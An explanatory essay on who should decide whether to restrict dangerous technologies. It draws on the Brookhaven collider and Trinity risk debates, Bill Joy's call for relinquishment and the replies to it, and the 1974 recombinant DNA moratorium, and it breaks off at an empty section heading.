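# Who should decide on restricting dangerous technology: scientists, philosophers, religious thinkers and the public

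## What a decision to restrict a technology involves

Some research could injure or kill people who have no part in it and never agreed to it. Governments, funding bodies and scientists themselves have at times limited such research, and the question now arises in genetics, the study of dangerous pathogens and artificial intelligence. People disagree about who should help decide. Scientists understand the work best, but they tend to want it done. Philosophers and religious thinkers have spent longer thinking about what people owe one another, and the public would bear the harm. A well-known starting point for the debate is *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds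 of knowledge.

A dispute over a particle collider illustrates what such a decision involves. Around 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that this might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with the nuclei around it, grow, and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists examined the idea and argued on theoretical grounds that it could not happen. They also looked for evidence in nature, such as the Moon having survived 4.5 billion years of bombardment by cosmic rays, and calculated upper limits on the risk. One group put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year run below 2 in 100 million and called this a safe limit. The other wrote, in the first version of its paper, that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still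 left "a comfortable margin of error".

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to the word "comfortable". With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. Both risk figures were upper limits and the true risk could well be zero, so Kent did not claim that the collider was dangerous. After his criticism, the second group withdrew its reassuring language, declined to say what limit would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version.

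### Forms of restriction

Brookhaven's critics pressed it to defer or cancel the experiments, but there are other ways to limit a technology.

- A ban forbids an activity outright. Joy's precedents for relinquishment are bans by treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.
- A moratorium is a temporary halt, voluntary or legally binding, often to give someone time to investigate.
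- A licence allows the activity to those who meet set conditions, and the licensing body can take it away.
- A containment rule permits the work but prescribes the physical surroundings, such as a sealed laboratory or a remote site. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has something of this in it, since it prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water and let them continue underground.
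- A funding condition attaches terms to a grant. It binds only those who want the money.
- A limit on publication leaves the research alone and restricts who may read the results.

Which restrictions are useful depends on how the harm would come about. In the collider case, people feared that running the experiment would itself cause harm, so keeping the results secret would have protected nobody. Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The laboratory work may be safe, but someone who reads the paper ten years later could use the results to cause harm.

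*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) gives an example from nuclear physics. In 1938, George Gamow and Edward Teller worked out how to calculate the rate of nuclear reactions inside stars, and Teller later used the same approach on questions about bombs. Weapons work also contributed to astrophysics. Debris from the first hydrogen bomb test contained newly formed heavy elements, which prompted ideas about how exploding stars make them. Suppressing the weapons side of this knowledge in 1938 would have required stopping research into why the sun shines. Joy thought that the commercial and military uses of nuclear technology were at least "reasonably separable", but that those of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were not, so checking compliance with limits on them would be much harder.

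### Four questions inside one decision

Someone deciding on any of these restrictions has to answer four questions, whether or not they notice that they are doing so:

1. How likely is the harm?
2. How bad would it be, and for whom?
3. What risk may anyone impose on people who did not agree to it?
4. Who has the authority to decide?

Estimating likelihood is a scientific matter, but it also requires judgement. The second collider group derived revised limits from the Moon that ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion, depending on how cautious its assumptions were. Severity is partly a scientific matter. A physicist can say what a strangelet would do to the Earth, and an epidemiologist can estimate how many people a virus would kill, but neither can measure how those deaths compare with the loss of people who would otherwise have been born later.

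What risk one may impose on others is a moral question, but facts can show that people answer it inconsistently. Under a British standard for nuclear waste sites, a risk of killing roughly five people was unacceptable if it exceeded one in a million per year. Kent scaled this up to the world's population and got a ceiling of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. The limit that the first collider group called safe is around two million times higher. This does not prove the British standard right, and a defender of the collider could reply that the standard is too strict or that the physics is worth some risk. But a society that applies the British standard to nuclear waste and accepts the collider group's limit should explain why it treats the two risks differently.

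Law and politics, not knowledge of physics, determine who has the authority to restrict a technology. Kent thought it plainly unsatisfactory that acceptable risk should depend on the personal criteria of whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult. He wanted societies to agree on acceptable limits ahead of time, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. The timing matters because people who already have a risk estimate and want to run the experiment are likely to find the risk acceptable.

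### The atomic test and the three-in-a-million figure

Joy writes that before Trinity, the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He says that a second calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, although Teller said that he later dismissed the prospect entirely.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train across the country to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Hans Bethe, later the project's chief theorist, did the calculations. In an interview transcribed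 in John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuading the others.

The calculation compares how fast fusing nuclei release energy into the hot air with how fast electrons in that air lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found in a secret 1946 report that the loss was greater at every temperature, even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts.

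Physicists have disagreed about how certain anyone could be in 1945 that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that ignition could not yet be ruled out, because nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s later showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. But Bethe (1946) argued that the theory needed no risky extrapolation, because the energies involved were below those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and that bombs of the time were "safe by enormous margins". Neither view includes a calculation that produces the figure of three in a million, and Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive a probability.

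The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would not proceed if the chance of vaporising the Earth proved to be more than about three in a million, and that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less" (reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The number was therefore originally Compton's threshold for stopping. H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and by 2000 Joy was presenting it as the result of a calculation. Others, including Horgan and Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire*, give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

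Those who have looked into the figure do not accept it as a probability. Bethe answered Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and in 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up off the top of his head. "Thus are urban myths born," the historian Richard Rhodes told Inverse. It is less clear whether Compton said it at all. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Kent leans towards thinking Compton did say it, because he apparently never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity, and surely would have if it had misreported him. This inference from Compton's silence is reasonable but not conclusive.

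Suppose the figure had been sound. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and the expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the population:

E = p × N = (3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) × (2.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 6,900

The physicists could in principle have calculated p, but they could not have learned from the calculation whether 6,900 expected deaths was too many. Kent asks whether anyone would approve an experiment *certain* to kill that number of people. If losing many lives is at least proportionally as bad as losing one, and if a community dislikes large gambles, then a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as those certain deaths. An Allied leader in 1945 might have said yes, because the war was killing far more. Someone in a neutral country, who ran the same risk for a much smaller share of the benefit, could reasonably have said no, even if the two agreed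 on the physics. Even Compton's reported remarks seem inconsistent. He told Buck that he would sooner see the Nazis win and enslave people than gamble with the survival of mankind, which sounds like a refusal of any risk, but his cut-off of three in a million allowed some.

If Bethe was right that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero, there were no expected deaths to weigh, but somebody still had to decide whether the calculation was good enough to act on. Konopinski and his colleagues conceded a remote possibility that the air would burn in some more complicated way and called for further work. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations.

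The expected number of deaths also leaves out most of what would be lost in an extinction, because N includes only the people alive at the time. Kent offers a deliberately crude estimate of the rest. If ten billion people live on Earth at any one time, each for a hundred years, and humanity lasts for the billion years the planet has left, there will be about 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. A three-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 300 billion lives, compared with 6,900 when only people alive at the time are counted. This estimate doesn't include the loss of every other species and of nearly all record of human culture.

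Many people resist this step. Álvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, thought it "absurd" even to multiply the risk by the present population. Kent himself admits it is hard to say who suffers when someone is never born. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the survivors could carry on. Anyone who answers no will not be persuaded by the larger number. The same reasoning also strengthens the case for a discovery that has a small chance of saving vast numbers of future people.

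Trinity did cause a more ordinary harm: fallout drifted over New Mexico counties where about 65,000 people lived, and later studies estimated that it probably caused several hundred cancers. The planners had paid little attention to the danger to local residents. Adding up expected deaths does not distinguish those residents from the scientists who chose to be there, so it cannot settle what may be done to people without their consent.

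### Being informed, being consulted and having a vote

Saying that the public should "take part" in a decision can mean that people should be informed, consulted or given a vote. People who are informed learn what someone plans to do and what might go wrong. People who are consulted give their views to decision-makers, who must listen but are free to disregard those views. People who have a vote make a choice that counts towards the result.

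The residents downwind of Trinity had none of these. Even the Oak Ridge physicists who measured the nitrogen reaction were not directly told why anyone wanted the data. The position was a little better before the naval bomb tests of 1946. Bethe informed the public by explaining in print why the sea would not catch fire. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, was roughly in the position of someone who is consulted but has no vote. He wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The letter went up to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but it is not clear that it changed anything.

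The available information can also be poor. The public reassurances about the Brookhaven collider relied heavily on the first version of the safety paper, and Kent found that in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

Consulting people, unlike just informing them, can reveal what risks they would accept. According to the excerpt in Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world*, ordinary people would not agree to an experiment with even a very small chance of destroying the world. This may be right, but it is a guess. Kent observes that Buck's readers in 1959 seem to have made no fuss about Compton's cut-off, which is weak evidence that people would accept such a risk.

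A vote gives people more power than consultation does, but it falls short of consent, because a majority can accept a danger on behalf of a minority that voted against it. When the danger is worldwide, a national vote also leaves out most of the people exposed to it, and no vote can include people not yet born.

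## Bill Joy's argument and the replies it drew

Bill Joy published his essay in the technology magazine Wired in April 2000. He traces it to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and the philosopher John Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Until then Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction. Kurzweil's next book troubled him further, especially a passage predicting that people would drift into depending on machines until they could no longer switch them off. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

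### The argument in six premises

Joy wrote a personal essay, not a formal argument, but his reasoning comes down to six premises:

1. Self-replicating technologies will let individuals cause mass destruction. Joy names genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of atoms and molecules. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus or a tiny self-copying machine can multiply after its release. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas with the new technologies "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them."
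2. Nobody can count on a defence or an escape. A nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet might attack the living things it was meant to protect, and colonising space would leave most people behind.
3. Inventors overlook the consequences of their work while they are absorbed in it. Joy includes himself, since he had never expected to meet such moral problems in computing, or at least not so soon.
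4. Commercial competition rewards silence about danger. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but companies are developing the new technologies, and "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers."
5. Research can continue after the original reason for it has gone. The Manhattan Project began from the fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop. Robert Oppenheimer argued for going on, because the United Nations, which did not yet exist, ought to know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy finds this reason strange and thinks momentum a likelier one, as the first test was nearly at hand.
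6. Collective values should determine the course of technology. Joy believes that everyone wishes for this, but that habit, desire, the economic system and competition are driving events instead.

Joy concludes that the only realistic alternative is relinquishment, which means giving up certain kinds of knowledge. His conclusion depends mostly on two claims: that individuals will be able to cause mass destruction, and that nobody will be able to defend against it. If either is false, much of the case for relinquishment fails, no matter how careless inventors and companies are. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that more knowledge and more goods are not worth a high risk of total destruction.

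Joy's claims about inventors absorbed in their work, companies that stay silent and the momentum of the bomb project are reasons not to leave the decision to the people who build the technology, even if the right decision is to go ahead. They do not show that anyone else would decide better. Joy seems to have been aware of this, since he writes that a dialogue about values would be more practical if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. He offers no procedure for finding out what the collective values are.

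Joy offers little evidence for the size of the risk. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of making it through. These numbers seem more exact than they are, as does the three-in-a-million figure for the atomic test.

Joy was also vague about which technologies and knowledge people should give up. He thought golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed with care. His main worry about genetic engineering was that someone could use it to make a plague. Critics nonetheless thought he wanted to stop whole fields, and at times he sounded as if he did.

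### Whom Joy wanted in the discussion

Joy hoped for a much larger discussion among "people from many different backgrounds", in settings with no bias for or against technology. He looked outside science for his ethics, though he did not name philosophers or clergy as decision-makers or propose a vote. He took from the Dalai Lama the ideas that societies need a stronger sense of universal responsibility and that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. He also drew on the French writer Jacques Attali, who had described four utopias that people have dreamed of: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. In fraternity, each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others, and this idea helped Joy see why he disliked Kurzweil's hope of near-immortality through robotics.

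Joy also cites his grandmother, a nurse for almost seventy years, who opposed taking antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. He thinks such common sense is often right before there is scientific evidence for it. She was right, because overuse of antibiotics did breed resistant bacteria. But Joy chose the example knowing how it had turned out, and plenty of sensible people also distrusted the first vaccines.

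Introducing readers' letters about Joy's essay, Wired claimed that members of Congress, theologians, artists and schoolchildren had joined the discussion. Joy himself had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take it up. According to its *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*, the Academy held meetings in 2000 and 2001, and a working group examined the claim by Joy and others that existing legal, economic and social controls on new technology were dangerously inadequate. The group's members were all specialists, drawn from molecular biology, science policy, philosophy, history of science, economics and international relations.

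In interviews, Joy was franker about the lack of institutions for making such decisions. He told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that people might not collectively choose a world where everything is possible, but that "we don't really have the mechanisms institutionally" to consider that choice and would have to develop new ones. In *Killjoy*, an April 2000 Salon interview, he predicted that scientists and businesses would resist interference and that governments would prefer to do nothing.

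Joy described the danger differently in two interviews. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies and did not want "crazy people" to get the technology. The difference matters because a regulator can inspect companies, and people who live near a laboratory can have a say in what it does, but nobody can inspect everyone who owns a computer. Someone who mainly fears individuals will therefore want to restrict information and tools.

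### The forum at Grace Cathedral

On 14 February 2001, Joy put his case to a geneticist, a roboticist, a biochemist, a philosopher and an ethicist at Grace Cathedral, an Episcopal church in San Francisco. The cathedral and its diocese sponsored the event with an Episcopal working group on science, a theological centre in Berkeley, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest association of scientists. About 200 people came, according to *Guiding Science*, a Mercury News report (Scheinin, 2001).

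Joy suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes when the consequences for society were dire, even if a gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. He said people had previously left the room when he told them he could imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group.

The three scientists objected. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, said that experimental gene therapies were already showing they could cure people, and asked whether anyone really wanted to give up understanding the human genome because of a speculative theory about sinister behaviour. James Heath, a biochemist who worked on nanotechnology, called self-replicating "nanobots" science fiction and said that researchers in his field were trying to save energy. Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, told Joy, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory,"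 because her robots needed the fast computers he had made.

The other two were more sympathetic. The philosopher Philip Clayton compared technology to a supertanker, which people can slowly steer but cannot stop, and asked the panel not to dismiss Joy's predictions without considering them. Joy had told a story, apparently apocryphal, about Native American elders who consider how each decision will affect the next seven generations. Clayton asked whether people vote for the good of the seventh generation or for their own. Audrey Chapman, an ethicist who directed the AAAS's programme on science, ethics and religion, criticised the idea that individuals should have a right to any technology they find advantageous, and wanted someone to assess the effects over several generations.

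The panel therefore split by profession, and the people whose work Joy wanted to limit defended it. With only five panellists this could be chance, but we would expect the same split if people are bad judges of their own field. The defenders also knew more about the work. Heath could tell the audience what nanotechnologists were doing, which a philosopher would have had to take on trust. But it was Clayton and Chapman who spoke up for later generations.

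Joy had weighed the sick child's interests against society's, and Culver made the good moral point that the issue was "all our health, which includes individuals". If a society gives up gene therapy, many of its members will die of diseases that the therapy could have cured, so society has an interest in allowing the therapy as well as in restricting it. Joy replied that the group may also benefit from not knowing everything. To take the argument further, they would have needed an estimate of the lives at stake on each side, which nobody had, and they were not required to reach a decision.

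Religion played a smaller part in the event than the venue suggests. Finney (2001), in *Bill Joy speaking Wed night in SF*, told readers to expect comments from theologians and scientists, but Counterbalance's *Panel Discussion* lists five speakers, none with a religious title. The most striking religious proposal came up before the event, in Joy's interview with Scheinin. Rabbi Zalman Schachter-Shalomi had once said that perhaps Jews should declare nanotechnology not kosher and the pope should declare it a mortal sin.

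The audience at Grace Cathedral may have disagreed with the panel. Salon reports that at an earlier forum at Stanford University, a crowd of about 1,000 responded well to Joy's call for limits, while his fellow scientists remained unconvinced.

### Whether relinquishment could work

The philosopher Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. He said it would need nearly everyone's agreement, and that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised cures, wealth and military power. He gave the example of nuclear weapons, which had spread even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because careful people would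 stop while reckless people carried on, and the careful would lack the knowledge to defend themselves. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on protections against their misuse.

Joy's argument has some historical support. His "shining example" was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the 1972 treaty. Charles Piller's Los Angeles Times column *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, otherwise friendly to Joy, called the treaty "a thin reed". Iraq and the Soviet Union had ignored their obligations or helped the weapons spread, and the treaty permits defensive research, nearly all of which is identical to offensive research. Joy conceded that checking compliance for commercial technologies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise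 privacy and trade secrets.

But the American decision suggests an answer to More. As Joy tells it, the United States stopped developing biological weapons because they take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy. A country in that position can make itself safer by stopping alone, since its enemies would otherwise copy its research. More assumes that the reckless would develop the technology anyway. That may be true of research that many groups can do, but it is less likely for work that only a few leading laboratories can manage.

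More also assumes that defence can keep up with attack. Joy doubted this, because a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only one to get through. If the danger is an accident, as Joy told Walker, doing more of the same work faster could increase the risk.

More's ethical objection compares Joy's argument to Pascal's wager, which held that believing in God was the best bet because it required little sacrifice and could bring an infinite reward. More thinks Joy rigs his bet in the same way, by assuming that relinquishment would also require little sacrifice and would probably succeed. More put the chance of success at practically zero and thought billions of people would die who could otherwise have benefited from new treatments. The criticism about lost lives is fair, because Joy mentions the promise of these technologies several times but never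 weighs the lives they might save against the lives they might end.

More goes further and says that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not consider it the most ethical choice for anyone who values the free search for knowledge and progress. People may run risks for what they value, but this risk would also fall on those who value other things, and they would have good reason to want a say in the decision.

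### How narrow a limit should be

Kurzweil, whose talk in the hotel bar had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how narrowly to define what should be given up. He rejected Kaczynski's wish to abandon all technology and thought that abandoning a whole field would fail too. Nanotechnology, for instance, results from countless separate projects that are all moving towards smaller parts. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

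Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular designs but continue working in the field. For example, the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had founded to prepare society for such technologies, proposed guidelines under which researchers would not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying.

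This is more practical than giving up a field, but it helps least with pathogens, which were the nearest danger. Kurzweil expected that ordinary biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and he admitted that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because a virus carries its own genes. For pathogens he relied on regulators, rapid medical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. Such surveillance would reduce privacy, which was also a concern about Joy's plan.

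Kurzweil found the example of computer viruses somewhat reassuring. He estimated that they do damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, and he expected a far stronger response to anything lethal. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Programmers learned to defend against computer viruses by going through many attacks, and the owner of an infected machine can wipe it and start again, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic.

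Fine-grained relinquishment also gives specialists more power, because most people can form a view on whether a field should exist at all, but few can tell whether a given design could copy itself outdoors. A wider group could set the aim, such as banning machines that can reproduce outside a laboratory, and engineers could work out which designs comply.

### How society shapes technology

In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued that both Joy and the optimists had tunnel vision, because they forecast a technology's future as if nothing else affected it. In 1940, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and that a power plant the size of a typewriter would drive cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Cost, protest, regulation and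 politics had all held back nuclear power. Technology and society change each other as they develop, which Brown and Duguid call "co-evolution".

Brown and Duguid's best example is genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents thought its spread was inevitable. Then European groups fought it through law and politics, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had to suspend its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions. Brown and Duguid observe that the question shifted from what companies could do to what they should do. These members of the public influenced the outcome by protesting and refusing to buy, though nobody had asked them to take part.

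The protests against genetically modified food count against Joy's claim that there were "no brakes". But shoppers had years to decide about modified food and could choose not to buy it, and people cannot refuse a virus in the same way. Protest also stops the technologies people dislike, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

Brown and Duguid also argue that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently, for example, destroys its own means of spreading. People can also change those surroundings through hygiene, health rules and disease tracking. This is a decent reason to doubt that a plague would kill everyone, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could kill tens of millions. Brown and Duguid accept that people may do savage things with these technologies.

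They also warn against exaggerating a threat. Thomas Malthus calculated in the eighteenth century that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold and food kept pace, but in the meantime people had used his argument to justify harsh treatment of the poor. A society that overestimates the dangers of technology might likewise decide that it can do without civil liberties.

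Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions rather than individual scientists refusing dangerous work. They had in mind institutions like those Americans created after industrialisation and again at the start of the atomic age. The contrast is a little unfair to Joy, who had also called for treaties and inspections, and who told Walker much the same thing about institutions. Brown and Duguid also do not say what the new institutions should look like. They credit people like Joy with raising the alarm, since a warning can lead society to prevent the disaster. That makes their optimism hard to test, because if no disaster comes, it could be because people heeded the warnings or because there was never much danger.

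### Open discussion and secret information

Joy wanted more people to discuss dangerous technologies but fewer to have the details. At Grace Cathedral he proposed limits on free speech to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. Critics called him an enemy of the open society, and he answered by asking what good a society is to people who cannot protect it from "these kooks". The panel did not discuss the proposal, although it would probably have affected the audience more than any other. Joy had suggested to Salon that a company might hold a secret patent on its work with a virus, then admitted that enforcing a patent nobody could read sounded like Kafka.

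In 2005, after scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, the US government put its full genome on the internet. The journal Science had required this as a condition of publishing the paper on the reconstruction. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called it "extremely foolish". They considered the genome more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because making a virus does not require plutonium. They would have published particular findings, such as which mutation might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and shared the full sequence only with scientists who gave security assurances. This is a very fine-grained form of relinquishment, and it suggests that the two men largely agreed when they had a concrete case to consider.

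Limits of this kind still allow public discussion. People do not need to see the genome of a deadly virus to debate whether anyone should publish it. But when someone applies the rule to a particular paper, only people with permission to read the paper can judge it, and outsiders cannot check whether they have withheld too much or too little. Kurzweil and Joy asked for an international dialogue and named governments, scientists, scientific societies and industry as participants, a narrower group than Joy had hoped for in 2000.

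Joy's other proposals also left the decision with small groups. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that centralised government schemes do not work and that scientists have to police themselves, with something like a Hippocratic oath and international organisations promoting ethical behaviour. This fits badly with his own claim that inventors fail to notice the consequences of their work, because an oath can't help a scientist who sees nothing wrong, though it could encourage one who sees a danger and hesitates to speak. When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do, Joy answered, "Catastrophe." By then he had written a book of prescriptions but was holding it back because they did not satisfy him.

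Joy also wanted to put a price on risk. At Grace Cathedral he spoke of entering it in corporate spreadsheets, and in an interview with Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, he proposed that insurers and actuaries take over some of the work of regulators. Dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the worst ones. This could work for a drug that harms some of its users, because insurers can learn from past claims and pay for the damage. But insurers have no past claims for a catastrophe that has never happened, and none could pay for a global pandemic, let alone an extinction. Somebody would still have to choose what probability to assign to the catastrophe and decide how much the lost lives count.

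Joy later moved towards his critics on defence. In the essay he had written that these technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields in time. In 2005 he and Kurzweil called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses, and by 2006 his investment firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation. But he didn't think this was enough. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes him saying in a talk that more technology cannot solve a problem with the management of technology.

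### The forecasts for 2030

Joy expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot. A millionfold increase in thirty years is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. Personal computers have improved greatly, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 run in large data centres full of specialised chips, not on the desktop machines Joy had in mind.

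Joy's view of machine intelligence has held up better than his critics' views. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2001 that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence or learning abilities of a five-year-old. AI systems now hold fluent conversations, write software and do parts of scientific research. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero out of five, and few would be so confident today. Robot bodies have developed more slowly, and no robot can build a copy of itself from raw materials.

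Joy's forecast for nanotechnology looks wrong. He thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years. Assemblers do not exist, and nanobots are still science fiction, as Heath described them.

Joy's forecast for biology is harder to judge. He told Salon that within twenty or thirty years, and probably sooner, "crazy people" would be able to design new diseases and build them on their own computers. Designing genetic sequences has become much easier, but making a working virus still takes a laboratory and practical skill, so knowledge alone has not yet been enough. People disagree about how much AI systems reduce the skill required. In 2006, Joy told Huang that he did not expect humanity to become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

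In one respect, AI has turned out easier to control than Joy feared. Training the most capable systems takes vast sums and buildings that are hard to hide, so governments can find out who is doing it, much as they could with nuclear weapons. But once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it, and some companies give the files away.

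## Scientists restricting their own research

Joy told an interviewer in 2003 that scientists would have to police themselves. Biologists had tried this about thirty years earlier, and people still cite their attempt as the model for self-governance, in which researchers or companies set and enforce their own rules. In this model, a specialist notices a danger that outsiders could hardly have seen, and colleagues agree to halt the riskiest work while they decide under what conditions it may resume. They cannot fine or imprison anyone who refuses, so they depend on funding bodies to withhold money, journals to reject papers and other scientists to disapprove.

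### The 1974 letter

Biologists were worried about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells in a dish cancerous. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory feared that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium that laboratories constantly use. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off on the work because he could not be certain he and his staff were safe.

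Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that Berg's group needed the warning because most early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves. People in a neighbouring field saw the danger first, which fits Joy's claim that inventors overlook the consequences of their own work.

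By the summer of 1973, other researchers had found easier ways to cut and join DNA. At a conference that June, one participant said that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards, but many people had already gone home. Those who stayed agreed to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

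In July 1974 the committee published a letter in the journal Science, titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its members asked scientists around the world to join them in deferring experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

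Some members of the committee had thought that even suggesting a moratorium infringed on scientists' right to choose their own experiments. The nearest precedent was a 1940 agreement among physicists outside Germany, Japan and Italy not to publish results that might help those countries build a bomb. Scientists nevertheless observed the moratorium. One company that sold the enzymes for cutting DNA enclosed a printed notice forbidding customers to use them for the experiments named in the letter. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments.

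### The conference and the guidelines

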